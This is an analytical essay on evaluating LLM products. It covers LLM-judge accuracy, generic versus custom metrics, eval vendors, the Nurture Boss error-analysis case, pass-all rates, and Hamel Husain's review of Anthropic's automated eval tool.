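The correction depends on knowing the judge's two rates accurately. Husain and Shankar suggest 30 to 50 good outputs in the final test. If a judge passes 48 of 50, its measured true negative rate is 96% and the estimated failure rate is about 6%. If it passes 46, the estimate falls to about 1%. For a somewhat weaker judge, Lee and colleagues calculate that a team would need about 200 labelled examples to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can make errors much worse when the judge is weak and its measured rates don't carry over to new data. A test of the size Husain and Shankar suggest can therefore show whether a judge is broadly usable, but it may be too small to measure how often a rare failure happens.

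A specific criterion doesn't guarantee that a judge will apply it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for judging two models' replies in 1,000 medical conversations. The judge's verdicts should have reversed too, but it kept the original verdict for 83% of one model's replies and 68% of the other's. Some of the reversed criteria may have been poor because a small language model wrote them, although the researchers checked them by hand. If the result holds for other judges, a team that writes its own criterion but skips the human labels could be as badly misled as one that uses a ready-made score.

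Generic scores can also contribute to a tailored one. *AutoMetrics* (2025) combines existing metrics with new ones generated from human feedback, and its scores correlate better with human judgments than those of competing methods. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) combines existing measures of whether an output is faithful to its source, though the improvement varies by field. In both, human ratings determine how much each metric counts.

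### Search, sorting and safety checks

Husain and Shankar mostly make exceptions for tasks where a rough or narrow measure is enough. Cosine similarity can help a retrieval step find listings that resemble a buyer's request, and measuring it can help a team debug the search. It can also show how varied a product's outputs are. If an assistant writes descriptions of ten different homes, a high average similarity across all 45 pairs would suggest that the descriptions are repetitive.

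Sorting traces is another such use. A helpfulness score that correlates only weakly with human judgment can't establish whether a reply is good, but the lowest-scoring replies may still include more failures than a random sample. Husain and Shankar recommend including some random traces in every batch, because a score will miss the kinds of failure it doesn't measure.

They also accept fairly general checks as *guardrails*, which run before a reply reaches the user and can block or rewrite it. Their examples include checks for profanity, leaked personal information and malformed data. They want guardrails to be conservative because a false alarm blocks a good reply. They also warn against using ready-made LLM guardrails without reading their prompts.

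Safety screening is the best case for going further than this. Error analysis relies on reading samples, which can miss rare events. If one reply in 1,000 is abusive, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none. A toxicity classifier can check every reply, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that automatic ratings of toxicity match people's fairly well. A company should also be able to test for abuse before its assistant abuses a customer. Husain and Shankar partly allow for this, since they suggest deliberately provoking a feared failure before building an eval for it.

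A general screen still covers only part of safety. A polite reply that steers a home buyer away from a neighbourhood because of the buyer's religion would pass a toxicity check, though it would break US housing law. A real estate company needs a specific test for this kind of steering, and it can write one from the law without first finding an example in its traces.

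## Eval vendors, dashboards and reading the data

A team can use a ready-made score safely if it knows the score's limits. Husain complains that many teams buy such scores to avoid investigating further.

### The tools trap

On Chain of Thought, a podcast co-hosted by Atindriyo Sanyal, co-founder of the eval vendor Galileo, Husain described how this happens. The episode dates from about mid-2025, since he said the course had just over 700 students, the same figure as that July.

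A team that wants someone else to take care of its product's reliability starts by asking which tool to buy. The vendor needs something to show in the pitch meeting, and a dashboard with scores for hallucination, toxicity and conciseness looks convincing to people who don't know better. The team connects the dashboard to its product and considers evaluation done. But the scores may have little to do with the product's actual failures, so the team still doesn't know what is going wrong or what to fix first. Husain said clients often came to him at this point, with no idea what to do next.

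Vendors have a practical reason to lead with generic scores, because they can demonstrate these scores before learning anything about the customer's business. They would need the customer's calendar to demonstrate a check for unavailable showing times.

In the March 2025 field guide, Husain says generic metrics impede progress by making teams believe they are measuring something useful and by dividing their attention among too many numbers. He has seen teams celebrate a 10% better "helpfulness score" while their users still struggled with basic tasks. He compares this to speeding up a website while its checkout is broken.

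The story shows that a score can rise while users struggle, but not that the score did any harm. Husain doesn't identify the teams or explain how he knew users were struggling. The teams might have neglected their users just as much without a dashboard. "Worse than useless" implies that they would have done better without the scores, and the guide has no comparison to show this.

Husain's experience also can't show how common the trap is, because teams that were happy with their dashboards had no reason to hire him. On the podcast, he said that six months earlier, confusion over these dashboards had brought in almost all of his consulting business. He added that people were getting much better at recognising the trap.

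### Nurture Boss

Husain's main example of the alternative is Nurture Boss, the company whose leasing assistant booked an in-person visit when it had promised a virtual tour. The review began with a spreadsheet of conversations, one per row. The reviewers wrote notes on anything the assistant did badly, used a language model to draft a list of failure modes from the notes, and matched each conversation to the list. They then counted the failures with a pivot table, an ordinary spreadsheet feature.

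Three types of failure accounted for more than 60% of the problems:

- conversation flow, such as missing context and awkward replies
- handoffs, when the assistant didn't recognise that it should transfer someone to a person
- rescheduling, especially the handling of dates

Nurture Boss's assistant failed 66% of the time on requests such as "let's schedule a tour two weeks from now". The company sorted the date failures into types, wrote tests for them and worked to improve the results. The assistant's success rate with dates rose from 33% to 95%. Husain says the review turned up so many problems that the company needed several weeks to fix them.

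Husain calls this a bottom-up approach, because the metrics come from the conversations. A top-down approach starts with common metrics such as hallucination and toxicity, adds some for the task, and often misses problems specific to the business. A thoughtful team might have guessed that a scheduling assistant would have trouble with dates, but it could not have guessed how often, or that dates would matter more than most of the other items on its list.

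The improvement is probably real, although Husain doesn't say how many requests the percentages are based on. Even with 12 requests before and 12 after, a rise from four successes to 11 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The 95% success rate could still overstate performance on new requests if Nurture Boss measured it on the same examples it used to fix the problem.

The Nurture Boss case shows that reading a few dozen conversations can reveal a common failure and give a team something specific to measure. Without a comparison group, it doesn't show how much worse another method would have done, and it is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from error analysis. Nurture Boss might have learned about the date errors from complaints, or a newer model might have handled dates better. A generic helpfulness score might even have led reviewers to the same conversations,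 since people who get the wrong date tend to object.

### Custom data viewers

Nurture Boss also built its own data viewer, a simple web page that shows each conversation beside a space for notes. Reviewers can filter conversations by apartment property or by channel (voice, text or chat), and the viewer counts the errors they record. Husain considers such a viewer the most valuable investment he has seen AI teams make. He has watched reviewers who use generic labelling tools search several systems to understand one interaction and copy their notes into a separate sheet. The extra work discourages them from reading many interactions.

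In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar recommend showing reviewers the result of an interaction as well as the messages. An expert can then answer "Has an appointment been made?" without interpreting a tool call. This would have exposed the mistake with the virtual tour.

Husain says teams with good custom viewers work ten times faster than teams without them. He gives no measurements, and a team that builds its own viewer is probably more interested in its data to begin with. Custom viewers have certainly become easier to build, as a developer can now make a basic one in hours with an AI coding assistant. Husain and Shankar accept that an off-the-shelf tool may be better for a company that has to coordinate dozens of reviewers and control what each can see. On the podcast, Husain also said he always wants an ordinary trace viewer like Galileo's, because it can be faster to search.

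### The vendors' side

In the Chain of Thought episode *Mindset Over Metrics*, Sanyal said generic metrics were necessary in some situations but "in no way sufficient". He said the problem was older than generative AI, since machine learning teams used to call a model good or bad based on one test score that treated all errors alike. The episode's summary uses the phrase "buffet of metrics" to describe Husain's criticism, but Sanyal said it.

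They differed more on where to start. Sanyal suggested that developers list the risks in their application and write an eval for each, while Husain wanted them to start with failures found in the data. Sanyal's method is better for risks that a company can foresee but must not wait to observe, such as breaking housing law. It helps less with problems like the virtual tour, which few people would think to list.

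Two of Galileo's marketing pieces give mostly the same advice as Husain. In *Closing the Confidence Gap*, Bronsdon (2025) tells companies to replace "one-size-fits-all benchmarks" with metrics for their own work and risks. Conor Bronsdon, the podcast's other host, worked for Galileo at the time. In *Custom Metrics Matter; Why One-Size-Fits-All AI Evaluation Doesn’t Work*, Staples recommends pass/fail scoring, three to five core metrics and early help from experts in the field.

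A custom metric can still be too broad. In Bronsdon's example, a bank lists seven requirements for its assistant, including accurate product information, risk warnings and customer privacy. Galileo's software turns the list into a prompt for an LLM judge, which gives an explanation and a single verdict of compliant or not. Husain and Shankar recommend separate judges, which would let the bank see at once whether it had a privacy problem or a missing warning. The sample judge also has no access to the bank's current rates, so it can't reliably check the product information.

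Galileo still sells ready-made scores too. Techzine's *Cisco strengthens AI observability by acquiring Galileo* reported more than twenty in April 2026. In its documentation, Galileo calls them a "comprehensive suite" that customers can expand with their own metrics, and advises customers to start with those most relevant to their product. Cisco has since completed the purchase, and Lin, in *Splunk Observability + Galileo*, promotes a library of evaluators that teams can use "on day one". Selling both kinds is consistent, but a product that works on day one appeals to the wish that Husain warns about. Whether it does harm depends on how many customers later write their own metrics, and none of these companies gives a figure.

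Husain uses such platforms himself, so his objection is to what they encourage people to do with them. He names LangSmith, Arize and Braintrust as the ones he encounters most often, says their core features are very similar, and has no favourite. When he helps clients choose, he gives more weight to the quality of a vendor's support than to its features. He often builds his own tools on top of these platforms and wants vendors to make it easier to export data in bulk and write notes back.

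Husain also has a financial interest in the argument. He sells consulting to teams that have got stuck with ready-made tools, and a course that teaches the alternative. He ended the Galileo interview with what he called a "shameless plug" for the course. This gives him a reason to emphasise the limits of ready-made tools, while vendors have the opposite incentive. But he and Shankar also give away detailed instructions that a team can follow with a spreadsheet. The bigger problem is that nearly all the evidence about the tools trap comes from people who sell either ready-made tools or the alternative.

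### Dashboards and the pass-all rate

Husain did not always object to dashboards. His 2024 essay about Rechat includes a Metabase chart of how often one specific error occurred in Lucy. A developer could tell from the chart what had gone wrong and whether a fix had worked. In March 2025 he criticised a dashboard because it displayed generic metrics.

Husain is now sceptical of dashboards in general. In an answer added to *AI Evals* after September 2026, he writes that he has "rarely found dashboards to be helpful" for reporting to managers and others outside the team, because readers have to work out for themselves what is important. He prefers a written explanation of what changed, the possible causes and the next steps, with charts made for the purpose. For example, if a support agent has got better at refunds but still handles cancellations badly, the report would show each trend with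 an explanation. He says a dashboard may be fine for a team that keeps presenting the same chart.

Metabase, which sells dashboards, makes the opposite case. It says dashboards give a company a shared record where leaders can follow pass rates, compare quality with the cost of each model, and keep the history when the team changes eval tools. Husain also doesn't address another argument for dashboards, which is that a report's author can leave out a bad result, while a fixed chart shows the same measure every month, good or bad. A company could sensibly use a few fixed charts of specific failures and have someone explain them.

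For organisations that insist on a single number, Husain suggests a "pass all" rate. An example passes only if it passes every check, so if 80 of 100 examples pass, the rate is 80%. Readers should be able to click through to the rate for each check. A team can also report one rate for each group of related checks, such as Nurture Boss's conversation flow, handoffs and rescheduling. Or it can separate the failures that should block a release from those it can tolerate. Husain prefers this to a weighted score, because when a score rises from 3.2 to 3.7, people feel good without knowing what has improved for users.

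The pass-all rate is easier to interpret than an average, but it depends heavily on the number of checks. If a product passes each of ten checks 98% of the time, and the failures are independent, its pass-all rate is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Adding a check can lower the rate but never raise it, so a team that looks harder for failures can seem to be getting worse. Husain warns that scores may not be comparable after the set of evals changes, and recommends tracking measures such as active users or lost customers over longer periods.

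False alarms add up in the same way. If a team uses ten LLM judges, each with a true negative rate of 95%, and their mistakes are independent, a flawless reply would pass all ten only about 60% of the time. Even at 99%, about one flawless reply in ten would fail at least one judge. The pass-all rate is therefore more reliable when most of the checks are code, which doesn't raise false alarms if the rule is right.

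Husain and Shankar suggest that a product passing 100% of its evals probably isn't facing hard enough tests, and that a 70% pass rate may be more informative. A manager who doesn't know this could easily conclude from a 70% pass rate that the product fails three customers in ten, but the rate isn't an estimate of how many customers are satisfied.

Comparing products is harder still, because teams use different checks and test data. Husain and Shankar advise large companies to standardise how teams review traces and validate judges, but to let each team define its own metrics. They strongly advise against offering company-wide helpfulness or coherence scores as a shortcut.

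### Anthropic's automated eval tool

In 2026 Anthropic released a tool for Claude Code that could look through traces, propose evals, write them and then use them to improve the application. Husain reviewed it on *Hamel's Blog* on 30 September, after he and the developer Isaac Flath tried it on conversations from an apartment leasing assistant.

Claude first suggested several possible failures and asked Husain and Flath to pick one to turn into an eval. It recommended the one about the rules for transferring calls. They hadn't read the conversations yet, so they couldn't tell whether this was a real or important problem, but they accepted the suggestion because they thought a typical user would. Claude then asked them to check its labels by skimming long conversations in a text file and reporting mistakes in a separate chat. Later it showed them only the total for each label and asked whether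 they would have scored any case differently.

The finished evaluator combined four checks:

- The assistant asks the caller to confirm the transfer once, and only once.
- It says nothing between the caller's consent and the transfer.
- It says nothing during or after the transfer.
- It doesn't mention the workings of its tools, for example by saying that it is "triggering" a transfer.

An LLM judge handled the first check and code handled the other three. A call that should not be transferred passed if no transfer took place. Any other call had to pass all four checks. Husain thought this was too much for one evaluator. He wanted a separate eval for each error, or at least to separate the judge from the code.

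The pass-all rate that Husain recommends uses the same rule, so combining the results can't be the whole problem. The team needs to have examined each check and be able to see its result separately. Husain had trouble doing this because Claude described the evaluator in confusing terms, and he wanted to read the code and the judge's prompt instead.

Husain also called the tool's performance the best he had seen from a tool that looks for issues in one pass. It found problems with formatting, voice conversations and handoffs to people. Handoffs were one of the three main problems that reviewers had found by hand at Nurture Boss. The result weakens any claim that only a person reading the data can find a product's problems, but not the claim that a person should decide which problems deserve attention.

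He concluded that he would "hold off for now". He preferred the free instructions he and Shankar had written for coding agents, which compete with the plugin, and he tried the plugin on only one product. The plugin's author told him he would update it in response to the criticism.

### Reading traces with an agent

Husain and Shankar have also changed how many traces they expect people to read by themselves. On Chain of Thought, Husain said they taught students to look at a minimum of 100, partly because students who were told only to continue until they stopped learning anything new were too intimidated to start. They now advise collecting about 100 varied traces and annotating at least 30 by hand. An agent then searches the rest for similar failures, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion. They still tell people to stop when they are no longer learning anything new.

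The reviewer does the first 30 by hand because an agent's early guesses can influence them, and they may then miss failures that take knowledge of the product to spot. Husain and Shankar also want a person to check how the agent groups the notes. For instance, a model might file users' repeated complaints about "lag" under general performance issues, and the team would overlook a specific problem with slow replies.

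Husain and Shankar include this method in their instructions for coding agents as a skill called "error-discovery". It has the agent build a review page, choose varied traces and organise the reviewer's notes. In a demonstration by Shankar, Claude Code sorts traces into clusters and picks examples from each. Whenever she adds a label, Claude updates the list of failure modes and looks for similar and different cases.

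Searching for different cases is important because 30 traces is a small sample. A failure that affects one trace in 20 has about a 21% chance of not appearing in 30 random traces, compared with about 0.6% for 100. An agent that only looked for more of what the reviewer had already described could miss it. Choosing varied traces reduces this risk if the failure is related to the features the agent uses to sort them.

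Draisma, in *Build your first eval in Claude Code with LangWatch (step by step)*, argues for skipping manual error analysis at the start. LangWatch, another eval vendor, has Claude Code write a first eval from the traces, and the team then improves that eval using the data it produces. Draisma says the belief that people must do error analysis first made sense when models were weak but "holds less now".

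Both sides now expect people and agents to work together, and they disagree mainly about who should go first. When Husain tried Anthropic's tool, he had to choose an eval without knowing whether it mattered, which is one drawback of letting the agent start. He did not then read the same conversations by hand and compare his list of problems with Claude's. That would have shown whether the 30 manual annotations reveal important failures that the agent misses or mostly help the reviewer understand what the agent has found.
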